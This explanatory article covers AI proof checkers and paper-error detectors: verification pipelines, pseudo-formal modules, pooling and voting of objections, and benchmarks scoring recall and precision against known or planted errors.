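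The best evidence that shared mistakes did not ruin DeepSeekMath-V2 is that mathematicians graded its final proofs highly. They credited it with solving five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and gave it 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates. The proofs of the fully solved problems had passed all 64 of the model's own checks, and on the others the model typically identified real issues in its work. But these problems resemble the contest problems on which it trained, so the result is weaker evidence about research papers, where a proof may depend on ideas missing from the training data of both the verifier and the meta-verifier.

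## Repeating the check: pseudo-formal proofs and a strictness setting

DeepSeek improved its critic by training it. A developer can also leave the model as it is and run the check several times. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, did this for problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The same commercial model both solves and verifies, in separate calls:

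1. The solver writes a proof and revises it once on its own.
2. The verifier goes through the proof step by step and lists the issues it finds in a bug report.
3. In an optional step, the model reviews the bug report and deletes issues that it considers unfounded.
4. The solver corrects the proof with the help of the report, and the program goes back to step 2.
5. The program accepts a proof only if it passes the verifier five times. It gives up on a proof that keeps showing critical errors or major gaps.

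The verifier labels every issue as a critical error or a justification gap. A critical error is a false statement or a fallacy. The verifier skips all later steps that rely on it, so that one early mistake doesn't produce an objection to every line that follows. A justification gap is an incomplete argument for a conclusion that may be true, so the verifier assumes the conclusion and goes on checking. In the flawed proof about primes, the step from N to r is a critical error, and the missing reason why no listed prime divides N is at most a justification gap.

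No person has to read the bug reports, so a false alarm uses computation rather than a mathematician's time. If the solver disagrees with an objection, it is instructed to reword the passage, as an author might after a referee has misread it. Because false alarms take up so little human time, the acceptance rule can be strict. Suppose the verifier wrongly objects to 10% of sound proofs and misses the flaw in 30% of flawed ones, independently each time. A sound proof then passes five checks in a row 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and a flawed one 0.2% of the time (0.3⁵). A journal could not reject 41% of its sound papers, but a program can try again. The extra rounds can do some harm, though. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar loop in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* and saw the model sometimes spoil a correct solution while revising it.

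With each of three models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5), the pipeline solved five of the six Olympiad problems. Without it, the same models scored between 21% and 38%, even when each picked the best of its own 32 attempts. These results are for the whole pipeline, and Huang and Yang offer only impressions from long use of the verifier alone. It seldom missed a critical error, and the errors it flagged as critical almost always needed some revision, but some of the justification gaps it reported were barely more than trivial steps. A program can handle such nitpicks, but a person reading the verifier's list needs some way to control how much it includes.

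### Splitting a proof into modules

Slim Barkallah, Luke Bailey and colleagues at Stanford University offer one in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*. Their method borrows its layout from formal proofs, which people write in languages such as Lean so that a computer can check them mechanically, but it keeps ordinary mathematical prose. It has four stages:

1. A language model translates the proof into modules. Each module states its premises, its conclusion and the argument that leads from one to the other.
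2. The model checks every module in a separate call. It takes the conclusions of the other modules that the argument uses as given, but checks that their conditions hold.
3. A further call, the calibrator, compares the resulting objections with the original proof and decides which to report, following a description of how strict to be.
4. The program repeats the procedure k times and pools the objections.

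The proof about primes might become three modules. "Remainder" in the table means the remainder on division by 4.

| Module | Premises | Conclusion | Argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | q₁, …, qₖ are all the primes with remainder 1, and N = 4q₁q₂⋯qₙ + 1 | N has a prime factor r with remainder 1 | N has remainder 1 |
| B | The same | None of q₁, …, qₖ divides N | None given |
| Theorem | There are only finitely many primes with remainder 1 | Contradiction | By A and B, r is missing from the list |

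The call that checks module A receives a short claim with a one-line reason, and 21 is a counterexample to the claim. The call that checks the theorem assumes A and B and finds no error, so the flaw produces only one objection. Barkallah and colleagues give a real example from an Olympiad problem, where a solution proved that a set cannot contain both d and −d, then later used this as if it meant that all nonzero elements of the set have the same sign. The checker caught the difference when the two statements were side by side in one module.

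The modules also keep each call short. Language models tend to do worse as their input grows, and in tests on competition proofs the average length of a module check did not grow with the length of the proof. But short calls are not enough by themselves. When Barkallah and colleagues skipped the translation and checked each original step in its own call, with the full solution in view, they needed six runs, or about 56 calls per solution, to match the recall of a single call that checked the whole proof.

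### Objections to the translation

Translation creates a new source of false alarms. If the translator drops a condition or overstates a lemma, the checker may correctly object to a module even though the original proof is fine. If the translator silently repairs a faulty step, the checker has no error to find. The translator's instructions therefore forbid both omissions and repairs. In the example above, the translator has to copy the wrong subscript in qₙ.

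Two checks guard against bad translations. Before any module check, the model compares the translation with the original, ignoring whether the mathematics is right, and sends it back if a module claims more than the original, less, or something different. After the module checks, the calibrator searches the original proof for the reasoning that each objection says is missing, and discards the objection if the reasoning is there. In the test on research proofs described below, the calibrator could discard an objection only by quoting the passage that answers it, and it was not allowed to overrule the checker's mathematics. This restriction prevents the calibrator from arguing away a real error, but it also keeps every false alarm caused by the checker's own misunderstanding.

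The calibrator mattered more than the comparison before it. On competition proofs, leaving out the comparison made the results slightly worse and cut the cost by about a quarter. When the calibrator passed on all the checker's objections without judging them, the results fell below those of the baseline, a single prompt that asks the same model which steps are wrong. Only part of that drop comes from bad translations, since the full calibrator also regrades every original step and can add errors that the module checks missed.

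### Setting the strictness

The checker classifies each problem it finds as a genuine gap that needs a new argument, an acceptable omission of routine work, or a slip that a small local change would repair. The calibrator then applies the chosen strictness, so it can report the wrong subscript in the proof about primes to an author but omit it for a training process. The false alarm about 261 should disappear at every setting. Strictness controls nitpicks and reduces false alarms only indirectly.

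Barkallah and colleagues varied the number of runs within each test and kept the description of strictness fixed. Other experiments show how much the wording of instructions can matter. According to *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), prompts tuned for finding errors made small models reject up to 37.3% of correct proofs. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) added one sentence to an AI code auditor's instructions, telling it to look for what the visible tests do not cover. The auditor then flagged 31 percentage points more of the defective programs, but also 21 points more of the correct ones.

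A strict reading can also produce an objection that is technically correct. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes a checker that accepted eight of eleven valid research-level proofs. It rejected one of the others for dividing by the diagonal entries of a positive semi-definite matrix. By definition those entries can be zero, but the human expert had taken for granted that they are positive in this field. Whether the objection is a false alarm or a nitpick depends on the intended reader, and a strictness setting helps only if the user can describe that reader.

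### What pooling does to precision and recall

Suppose we run the check several times and pool the objections, counting repeats once. Another run can add objections to the list but never remove any, so neither the number of real errors found nor the number of false alarms can fall. Recall therefore rises or stays level. Precision falls if the false alarms vary more from run to run than the real errors do, because new objections lengthen the list and repeated ones don't.

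As an example, take a paper with four real errors. Each run finds two of them with a chance of 80% and the other two with a chance of 20%. There are also 40 false alarms that the critic might raise, each with a chance of 5% per run. If all these chances are independent, the pooled list contains on average:

| Runs | Real errors | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
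| 2 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 7.4 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 3.7 | 13.5 | 0.92 | 0.21 |

Precision here is the average number of real errors divided by the average length of the list. If each objection takes 20 minutes to check, a reader of the first run's list spends 40 minutes per real error. The seven further runs add about 13 objections and 1.7 real errors, so the reader spends about 158 minutes per additional error.

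A majority vote has the opposite effect. If the program reports only objections raised in at least five of the eight runs, almost no false alarms survive. It still reports each of the two easy errors 94% of the time, but each of the hard ones only 1% of the time, so recall is no better than with a single run. Real critics gain even less from voting. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that majority votes over as many as 16 runs of a small model barely changed its score, which suggests that it repeated many of its mistakes. Letting the model reason for longer in a single run helped much more.

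Huang, Tang and colleagues also found that majority voting barely helped. Results improved steadily with more runs when they instead rejected a proof if any run reported an error. They call this rule pessimistic verification, and Barkallah and colleagues adopted it. The most efficient version from Huang, Tang and colleagues checks the whole proof, then its halves, then its quarters, and stops at the first error it reports. With GPT-5-mini, it caught about 84% of flawed Olympiad solutions, up from about 68%, but accepted 86% of correct ones, down from 92%.

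In Dong's experiment on code, the programs had already passed the tests the auditor could see, so the remaining bugs were hard to find. One reading caught 10.7% of the defective programs on average. Eight pooled readings caught 30.0%, but they also flagged 16.0% of the correct programs at least once. Twenty pooled readings from three families of auditors caught 48.2% of the defective programs and flagged 36.0% of the correct ones.

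### Competition proofs

Barkallah and colleagues first tested their method on Pandit and colleagues' Hard2Verify benchmark, which contains 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for 80 recent competition problems. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours labelling each of the 1,860 steps as correct or incorrect, and found 780 incorrect. Because every step has a label, precision can be measured directly.

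The pseudo-formal method and the baseline both used GPT-5.4 mini, and each pooled eight runs. Each found around 90% of the incorrect steps, but the pseudo-formal method flagged 28% fewer correct steps per proof. When the task was only to judge whether a proof contained any error, the pseudo-formal method caught more of the flawed proofs, but its precision was not always higher.

These figures count steps, not separate errors. Hard2Verify counts a step as incorrect if it builds on an earlier mistake, so a single false lemma can account for several incorrect steps. A critic that finds the lemma and marks every later step gets credit for each incorrect one, although an author would need to hear about the lemma only once. The 28% reduction shows that the method marks fewer sound steps, but it doesn't directly measure how many fewer objections a reader would have to check.

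### Research papers with known errors

For research mathematics, Barkallah and colleagues built ArxivMathGradingBench from 100 papers that their authors had corrected, containing 109 known errors. They found the papers by searching the revision comments of mathematics papers posted to arXiv between 2023 and 2025 for mentions of a repaired lemma, theorem or proposition, then checking the candidates by hand. One error was a calculation in a lemma that didn't affect the main results, while another, according to the paper's author, affected the main result, which might or might not be true. The critics read the uncorrected versions and had to locate the errors.

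After eight runs, both methods still missed roughly 40% of the known errors, and both reported several errors per paper that did not match any known error. The pseudo-formal method found more of the known errors and reported fewer unmatched ones at every number of runs.

An unmatched objection isn't necessarily a false alarm. The authors may have overlooked other errors, or corrected them without a comment. Suppose a critic makes six objections to a paper with one known error, and one objection matches it. The measured precision is 1/6, or about 0.17. If two of the other five objections point to real errors that nobody recorded, the true precision is 3/6 = 0.5. In general, if m is the measured precision and u the share of unmatched objections that are real, the true precision is

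m + (1 − m)u.

Since u cannot be negative, the measured precision is a lower bound on the true precision. The bound can be very loose, and u can differ between critics, so a critic with lower measured precision may have higher true precision.

Huang, Tang and colleagues give some idea of how much u can vary. They read a sample of cases where their method rejected an Olympiad solution that the benchmark listed as correct, and judged the reason for each rejection.

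| Model | Critical error | Minor error | Unfounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

Most of the apparent false alarms from the three stronger models were real errors that the benchmark's graders had missed, but nearly all of those from the small Qwen model were false. An incomplete list of errors therefore understates precision most for good critics. Strictness also affects the GPT-5 row, where the nine minor errors count for or against the critic depending on whether the reader wants to hear about them.

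Even the lower bound depends on accurate matching. Barkallah and colleagues had a language model decide whether an objection referred to the same place as a known error, or to a place inside it. If the known error is in Theorem 1, an objection to any step in the proof of Theorem 1 counts as a match, even if that step is correct. Such lucky matches raise the measured precision. They also tried a stricter rule on 35 of the papers, requiring the same theorem or lemma number, and the pseudo-formal method led by more.

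### Refereed solutions to research problems

The third test set, FirstProofGradingBench, uses referee reports to avoid both problems. It draws on First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on problems from their own research, which they have solved without making the solutions public. In *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), referees graded 39 solutions produced by four AI systems for ten problems. They often found that a solution treated routine parts in great detail but passed over the hardest step, or cited a paper that did not contain the claimed result. First Proof has since changed its scoring to account for the effort of reading such proofs. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), an incorrect solution in the third batch, in October 2026, could receive negative marks, while a blank one received zero.

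Barkallah and colleagues left out one system whose solutions contained very many errors. From the rest, they kept only solutions that the referees agreed either needed major revisions or were essentially flawless. That left 16 proofs, 13 flawed and 3 correct, in which the referees' reports identified 24 distinct errors. A critic now had to explain each error correctly as well as locate it. Two or three experts had searched each proof for errors, so an objection that none of them made is much more likely to be a false alarm than in the arXiv test, although all the referees can still miss the same error.

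Both methods used GPT-5.5 with web search, and their instructions reflected the referees' complaints. The model had to look up the exact statement of every cited theorem and confirm each condition, and report an error if it could not.

| | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, one run | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Pseudo-formal method, one run | 0.66 | 0.77 |

The pseudo-formal method found more errors than the baseline at about the same precision. Additional runs raised its recall only to 0.71 and hardly changed the baseline's, so the model kept missing most of the errors that a single run missed. In the invented example above, by contrast, eight runs find nearly every error.

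The set contains 24 errors, so the difference between 0.54 and 0.66 is about three errors. A language model again did the matching. Barkallah and colleagues checked eight of the matches it credited to their method and disagreed with two. If a quarter of all those matches were wrong, the precision of 0.77 would fall to about 0.58, though eight cases are too few to rely on. They did not check the baseline's matches this way. The set also contains only three correct proofs, so it gives little information about how often either method objects to a correct proof.

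The method's advantage comes with a higher computing cost. One run on an arXiv paper cost about 97 cents, compared with 9 cents for the baseline, and eight runs cost $7.72, compared with $0.76. If a mathematician spends 20 minutes checking each objection, avoiding one false alarm is probably worth more than the difference to anyone paying for that time. A tenfold increase would be harder to justify in a training process that checks millions of proofs.

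### Voting on each objection

Pooling repeats the search for errors, whereas OSVerify, the system in Nie, Ye and colleagues' *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), mostly repeats the judging of objections. A proposer reads the whole proof and then smaller and smaller parts of it, and lists every possible error. A validator then judges each objection 16 times, with the full proof in view, as unfounded, minor or substantial. The program rejects the proof if the share of "substantial" verdicts on any objection reaches a chosen threshold. A false alarm therefore leads to rejection only if the validator repeatedly judges it substantial, while a real error can still count even if the proposer finds it only once.

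Nie and colleagues have a different reader in mind, an expert who reads the AI-written proofs that pass the check and hopes to find a valid one. Let v be the share of proofs that are valid, a the share of valid proofs that the checker wrongly rejects, and d the share of invalid proofs that it rejects. For each valid proof that gets through, the expert reads on average

1 + (1 − v)(1 − d)/(v(1 − a))

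proofs. The aim is to make d as large as possible while keeping a below a fixed limit, because valid proofs of hard problems are rare and losing one is costly.

When the checker simply votes on whole proofs, more votes soon stop helping. They show more accurately how often the model would reject a proof, but cannot make the model better at telling valid proofs from invalid ones. Google's developers have also argued against plain repetition for their paper-checking tool. On solutions to First Proof problems, with at most 5% of valid proofs rejected, voting with the open model gpt-oss-120b rejected 35.9% of the invalid proofs and OSVerify rejected 58.0%. If one proof in twenty is valid, an expert who reads only the accepted proofs reads about 9.4 for each valid one with OSVerify, compared with 13.8 with voting.

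Nie and colleagues also added their validator to the pseudo-formal method on Hard2Verify. With false rejections limited to 5%, this raised the share of flawed proofs rejected from 89.6% to 94.4%. When they allowed no false rejections, voting on the pseudo-formal method's verdicts rejected no flawed proofs, because a sound proof drew at least as many rejections as any flawed one. With the validator, the method rejected 92.6% of flawed proofs. The researchers chose the thresholds on the same proofs they used for the test, so thresholds fixed in advance would probably give somewhat weaker results.

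## MathErrataBench: a test in which extra objections cost nothing

A benchmark's scoring affects the trade-off between missed errors and false alarms. MathErrataBench, the test of mathematics papers in *K2-Horizon*, counts only the errors found.

The K2 Team collected 200 preprints, mainly in numerical analysis, the study of how well computers can approximate solutions to mathematical problems. A critic receives the source text of a preprint and returns a list of objections. For each objection, it must give the location, an explanation, a severity, and what kind of thing is wrong (a formal result, a claim in the prose, an algorithm or something else). The team compares these lists with 717 known errors, about 3.6 per paper, most of which it found from corrections in later versions of the preprints.

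These errors occurred naturally, whereas planted ones can look contrived. But the list contains only flaws that somebody noticed, so it probably underrepresents the kinds that authors and readers tend to miss. The later versions are also public, so a model may have seen some of the corrections during training.

Each known error is a single underlying defect, so a false lemma counts once, even if many later steps rely on it. Of the 717 known errors, 210 are broken proof steps and 173 are missing or violated premises. Another 224 are overclaims, which are statements stronger than the paper's proofs support. One overclaim is that shrinking a parameter makes an algorithm converge superlinearly (faster than any fixed rate), when the analysis proves only a linear rate for each fixed value of the parameter.

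### Minor, moderate and serious

The K2 Team rates the severity of each known error by the repair it needs. *K2-Horizon* sorts its published examples by kind of defect instead, so the examples below illustrate the rules but do not reflect the team's own ratings.

| Severity | Repair needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | A short, routine, local fix that weakens no substantive claim | A proof applies an operator to a smoothed input that may lie outside the operator's domain. This is minor if a routine argument shows that the input lies inside it. |
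| Moderate | More than a routine fix, such as a contained new argument or a limited weakening | A theorem claims an error of order h⁴ where the paper's formula gives h³. The theorem survives with a weaker rate. |
| Serious | An essentially new proof or a major loss, or no known repair | A lemma claims convergence of functions together with their derivatives, but the results it cites give convergence of the functions alone. This is serious if the main argument needs the derivatives and no similar proof supplies them. |

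Typos, such as the wrong subscript in the proof about primes, don't count. The failed step from N to r in the same proof is harder to rate because the repair keeps the proof's strategy but needs a different N and an additional theorem. One rater might call this a contained new argument, and another might call it an essentially new proof.

Severity does not depend on whether the affected result is a main theorem, so an error in a side lemma can be serious, and one that weakens the result the paper is usually cited for can be moderate.

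### GPT-6 Astra finds the most

The K2 Team ran each of eleven models once on every paper, and the table below shows eight of them. The last column gives how often a model that found an error also correctly reported its severity, the kind of target and, for formal results, the theorem or lemma.

| Model | Known errors found | Serious errors found (of 47) | Found errors also described correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
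| GPT-6 Astra | 77.4% | 45 | 54% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.1% | 39 | 42% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 53.8% | 38 | 56% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 51.9% | 37 | 51% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.5% | 42 | 49% |
| Kimi K3 | 48.8% | 32 | 54% |
| K2-Horizon 375B | 35.7% | 26 | 43% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 21.6% | 25 | 44% |

Part of GPT-6 Astra's lead may come from its reasoning setting, which was at maximum while GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini-3.8-Flash ran at medium. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, judged whether objections matched known errors, and the K2 Team did not measure whether it favoured the two OpenAI models in the test. Zubeldia and colleagues checked their three AI judges for such favouritism and found no sign that a judge credited reviewers from its own company with more detections.

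Even GPT-6 Astra found every known error in only 92 of the 200 papers. All eleven models missed the same 72 errors, 57 of them minor. Overclaims in the prose were especially hard to find. The average model found 35% of them, compared with 53% of broken proof steps. The only serious error that every model missed was a claim in the prose.

GPT-6 Astra's lead is much smaller on serious errors. GLM-5.3, a model with openly available weights, found 42 of the 47, three fewer than GPT-6 Astra. Of the other 670 errors, GPT-6 Astra found about 510 and GLM-5.3 found 327.

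### What the longer lists could contain

GPT-6 Astra raised about 15 objections per paper, while the other models raised between 2 and 7. *K2-Horizon* acknowledges that models that raise more objections have an advantage, because an objection that matches no known error is not penalised.

GPT-6 Astra found 555 known errors, or about 2.8 per paper. If one objection matches each of these errors, about 12.2 objections per paper match no recorded error. As with the arXiv test in the previous section, the share that matches, here 0.19, is only a lower bound on precision, because some unmatched objections may be real. The last column again assumes that each objection takes 20 minutes to check.

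| Share of unmatched objections that are real | Real errors among 15 objections | Precision | Reader's time per real error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.8 | 0.19 | 108 minutes |
| 25% | 5.8 | 0.39 | 51 minutes |
| 50% | 8.9 | 0.59 | 34 minutes |
| 75% | 11.9 | 0.80 | 25 minutes |

Some evidence favours the lower rows. When Huang, Tang and colleagues examined 20 apparent false alarms from GPT-5 on Olympiad solutions, 18 of them identified real errors. But those were reasons for rejecting a whole solution, and a critic that lists 15 problems in one paper is probably including many weaker objections. Experts confirmed 83% of the flags from the checker in *To Err Is Human*. For GPT-6 Astra to reach that precision, about 79% of its unmatched objections would have to be real, and the average paper would contain at least 13 errors rather than the 3.6 on record. That is possible if many of the errors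 are minor, but a referee may not want those reported.

In every row, a referee who checks all of GPT-6 Astra's objections spends five hours, compared with 40 minutes to two hours and 20 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol's list of two to seven. GPT-5.6 Sol found about 1.9 known errors per paper. GPT-6 Astra's list adds 8 to 13 objections and about 0.84 known errors, so each additional known error takes roughly 190 to 310 minutes of checking. That is worthwhile for an author who would spend 400 minutes to get an error repaired, but not for a reader who would spend only 40. The checking time per useful objection is lower if some of the objections that match no known error are also worth having.

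A referee looking only for serious errors gets even less from the longer list. Across all 200 papers, GPT-6 Astra made between 1,600 and 2,600 more objections than GLM-5.3 and found three more of the known serious errors. The referee would have to read at least 530 more objections for each additional serious error, unless the labels made it clear which ones to open.

Some lists may also be much longer than the average of 15. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) compared AI comments with human reviews of 20 computer architecture submissions and found that between 4 and 54 AI comments per paper matched no human concern. The share of unmatched comments tended to be higher on papers where the tool recovered more of the human comments.

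### Sorting by severity

Severity labels could save much of this time if they were accurate. The eleven models gave the right severity, target and result label for only 41% to 56% of the errors they found. The severity alone may be right more often, since all three must be right to count, but *K2-Horizon* gives no separate figure for it.

If a critic mislabels the severity of its objections, a referee who relies on the labels may miss serious errors or spend time on objections that aren't serious. Suppose a referee for all 200 papers reads only those of GPT-6 Astra's 3,000 objections that it labels serious. Suppose also that it applies this label to 36 of the 45 serious errors it finds and to 5% of its other objections. The referee then reads about 184 objections, which takes 61 hours instead of 1,000, but never sees the other nine serious errors the critic found. If the critic instead labels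 20% of its other objections serious, the referee has to read about 627 objections, which takes 209 hours, to find the same 36 errors. Because so few objections identify serious errors, exaggerating the severity of even a small share of the rest means that most objections labelled serious are not.

Sorting by severity does not remove false alarms either. A false alarm has no true severity, and a critic that misreads a key definition may report the supposed flaw as fatal. The team's scale also does not measure how central a result is, so a referee short of time would want to sort by location too. That helps only if the critic has named the right theorem.

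### How a scoring rule changes the best number of objections

Suppose a critic is considering one more objection, which has a chance c of matching a known error that it has not yet reported. Under MathErrataBench's rule, the objection raises the expected score whenever c is above zero. A rule that awards one point for each match and subtracts λ points for each unmatched objection gives an expected gain of c − λ(1 − c), so the objection is worth raising only if

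c > λ/(1 + λ).

The threshold is 0.5 when λ = 1 and about 0.05 when λ = 0.05. The benchmark's designer can choose λ to suit a particular reader. If λ = f/(B − t), the threshold is f/(B − t + f), the same threshold a reader used in the first section to decide which objections to check.

Another common rule is the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. If a critic makes R objections, of which M match, and there are G known errors, then

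F1 = 2M/(R + G).

One more objection raises the expected score only if its chance of matching, c, is greater than M/(R + G), which is half the current F1. A critic with an F1 of 0.6 should therefore raise only objections with a more than 30% chance of matching.

This rule would change the ranking above. With 3,000 objections and 555 matches, GPT-6 Astra's F1 would be about 0.30. No other model averaged more than seven objections per paper, so GPT-5.6 Sol would score at least 0.37. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 would also overtake GPT-6 Astra.

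Such a ranking would be unfair to GPT-6 Astra if most of its unmatched objections are real, because both rules count a real error as a false alarm if it is missing from the list. Suppose an objection has an 80% chance of being real, but the list records only a quarter of the real errors. The chance of a match is then about 20%, so any λ above 0.25 would discourage the critic from raising the objection. The K2 Team's decision not to penalise unmatched objections avoids this problem, but it means the benchmark cannot distinguish a thorough critic from an indiscriminate one.

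A simpler remedy is to limit the number of objections. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of Nature-family papers, allows an AI reviewer up to five comments per paper by default, so the reviewer must choose its best ones. The study computes precision, recall and F1 against points that human reviewers made and experts judged good. But the human reviewers made ten such points per paper on average and as many as 36, so five comments may be too few for a paper with many problems.

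### Planted errors and uncounted false alarms

Litvak's study of psychology papers also measured recall, but it recorded the length of each system's list of objections. The table shows six of the eleven systems. Each system read ten papers with ten planted errors per paper.

| System | Planted errors caught (of 100) | Objections | Objections per planted error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 | 10.7 |
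| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 60 | 421 | 7.0 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 56 | 278 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with thinking | 52 | 227 | 4.4 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 | 4.2 |

Systems that caught more errors generally made more objections, but when GPT-5.5 reasoned before answering, it made 192 fewer objections and caught five more errors. With reasoning, GPT-5.4 made 143 fewer objections and caught four fewer errors. Litvak warns that differences of a few errors mean little, but the drops in the number of objections are large.

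The last column doesn't measure precision. The papers already had flaws before Litvak planted errors in them, and nobody checked whether the objections that didn't match a planted error were correct. Litvak concludes that "Recall is now measurable; precision is not". The recall figures also have a weakness, because an AI judge matched objections to planted errors and Litvak only spot-checked its work.

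Longer lists did not help with every kind of error. All seven errors that no system caught were omissions, such as a deleted statement about which measures the researchers had collected. The general-purpose models caught no further errors when they were run three times.

Reviewer3, a commercial tool, catches the fewest errors but also makes the fewest objections per error caught. It is designed to return a few high-priority comments, which puts it at a disadvantage in a ranking by recall. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) found that it averaged 7.4 comments on machine-learning papers, compared with 19.0 for OpenAIReview, an open-source tool, running on GPT-5.5. They also planted errors in papers from eight fields and measured only recall. OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 did best, at 71.6%.

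Votes from users of the public release of OpenAIReview give some evidence about the unmatched comments. Positive votes outnumbered negative ones by 1.44 to 1, so about 41% of the votes were negative. Users who gave a reason complained mostly of false positives and minor nitpicks, even though the model is instructed to check first whether the surrounding text resolves a concern. The votes are only a rough guide to precision, since users choose which comments to vote on and can dislike a correct one.

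### Judging objections to unaltered papers

Zubeldia and colleagues tried to measure both sides. They made four versions of each of their 30 papers. One was unaltered, and the other three each had four planted errors, one each in citations, numerical results, mathematics and general matters such as internal consistency. The errors were graded as subtle, clear or blatant. In mathematics, a subtle error started a sum at n = 0 instead of n = 1, which caused a division by zero. A clear one replaced a sum with a product, and a blatant one gave the wrong formula for a standard quantity in relativity. These grades describe how far the text departs from the original, whereas the K2 Team's describe how hard the error is to repair.

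MathErrataBench measures recall on the altered copies, which contain 357 planted errors in total. It uses the unaltered copies to judge whether reviewers' objections are correct. An AI model first picked out the clear objections in each review, leaving aside tentative ones. Further checks then classified each of these clear objections as a confirmed issue, a false positive or ambiguous.

With both measurements, the researchers could see how changing the prompt affected the whole list. They had GPT-5.5 read the astrophysics papers with three different prompts.

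| Prompt | Planted errors found | Planted mathematics errors found | Objections to unaltered papers judged false |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence asking for a referee report | 60.5% | 73.8% | 8.7% |
| 471 words naming four kinds of error to look for | 68.9% | 90.5% | 17.1% |
| Nearly 6,000 words of detailed instructions | 61.3% | 75.6% | 3.4% |

On a benchmark that measured only recall, the 471-word prompt would beat the longest one, even though its rate of false objections was five times as high. Most of the additional false objections were about mathematics. On the machine-learning papers, however, the longest prompt found more errors than the 471-word one (81.1% against 76.1%) and had a lower rate of false objections (13.0% against 21.4%).

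Most of the systems in the main comparison had false-objection rates below 10%. The team's own reviewer, Skepthical, had rates of 2.8% on astrophysics and 4.0% on machine learning, and found 70.6% and 76.7% of the planted errors. The false-objection rates probably understate the share of objections a reader would want to dismiss, because ambiguous objections don't count as false and a trivial but correct objection can count as a confirmed issue.

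The test's main weakness is its AI judges. When they decided whether a review had found a planted error, they could compare the review with a record of the error, and the correlation between any two judges' votes was at least 0.90 (1 would mean identical votes). They had no such record when deciding whether a general objection to an unaltered paper was false, and the correlation fell to between 0.32 and 0.58. One of the researchers checked the judges' decisions about planted errors on a single paper and agreed with 127 of 132. In the other five, the judges said the review had found the error and the researcher disagreed. Nobody checked the judges' less reliable decisions about false objections.

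The computer-algebra module used to judge the mathematics objections had also helped to produce Skepthical's objections. It extracts statements with a language model, then tests whether two expressions are equal or whether the units agree. These tests are better suited to checking for a wrong coefficient than for a lemma applied outside its hypotheses, and more than half of the known errors in MathErrataBench are broken proof steps or missing premises.

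Mathematicians would therefore have to judge many of GPT-6 Astra's roughly 2,400 unmatched objections. Judging all of them at 20 minutes each would take about 800 hours. Zubeldia and colleagues spent only $43 on adjudicating false positives for the whole astrophysics set, which makes AI judging attractive. But mathematicians could also estimate precision by judging a random sample of 100 unmatched objections, which would take about 33 hours. If they agreed on what counts as an error, the sample would give the share of unmatched objections that are real to within about ten percentage points.

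## Scanning published papers in bulk

Unlike a benchmark, a scan of the published literature has no list of known errors, so the errors it counts are only objections until somebody checks them. Two scans from late 2025 differ greatly in how much checking people did. In *To Err Is Human*, researchers ran a checker built on GPT-5 on 2,500 AI papers and judged a sample of its objections themselves. Rivin (2025), in *From Euler to Today*, reported error rates for tens of thousands of mathematics papers, but not how many of the errors a person had confirmed.

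### A checker limited to objective mistakes

The GPT-5 checker reports only mistakes with a clear right or wrong answer, such as an invalid step in a proof or a table that contradicts the text. Its instructions rule out comments on novelty, writing quality and the choice of experiments. It works in four steps:

1. GPT-5 reads the paper and lists objective mistakes.
2. A second GPT-5 call examines each one, deletes those it considers false, and marks the ones that may be substantive.
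3. GPT-5-mini sorts the remaining objections by where the mistake occurs (mathematics, text, table or figure, cross-reference).
4. GPT-5 proposes a correction or answers that there is no immediate fix.

The 2,500 papers came from the conferences NeurIPS and ICLR and the journal TMLR. The scan raised an average of 4.66 objections per paper, 54% of them about mathematics, and only 19 papers had none. The whole scan cost under $1,250. Checking all of the roughly 11,650 objections at 20 minutes each would take about 3,900 hours. The researchers checked 316, from 60 papers.

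### Real mistakes and substantive mistakes

| | Number | Share of objections | Reader's time for each, at 20 minutes per objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objections checked | 316 | 100% | 20 minutes |
| Real mistakes | 263 | 83% | 24 minutes |
| Real and substantive mistakes | 86 | 27% | 73 minutes |

Only about one objection in four was both right and substantive, so a reader who wants only substantive mistakes spends about three times as long finding each one as they would expect from the 83% precision.

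*To Err Is Human* calls a mistake substantive if it could change a result, alter how readers interpret the findings, or confuse them in a way that isn't obvious. This definition includes some mistakes that a routine repair would fix. For example, one paper gives the derivative of log(1 + e^(−μ)) as −μ/(1 + e^μ), where the numerator should be −1. Both the checker and the human reviewer called this substantive, although fixing it means changing one character. So probably less than 27% of the objections identify flaws that need a new argument.

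Many of the mistakes also seem to have been easy to repair. The checker proposed 207 corrections for 240 confirmed mistakes, and the researchers accepted 157, or 76% of the proposals and 65% of the mistakes.

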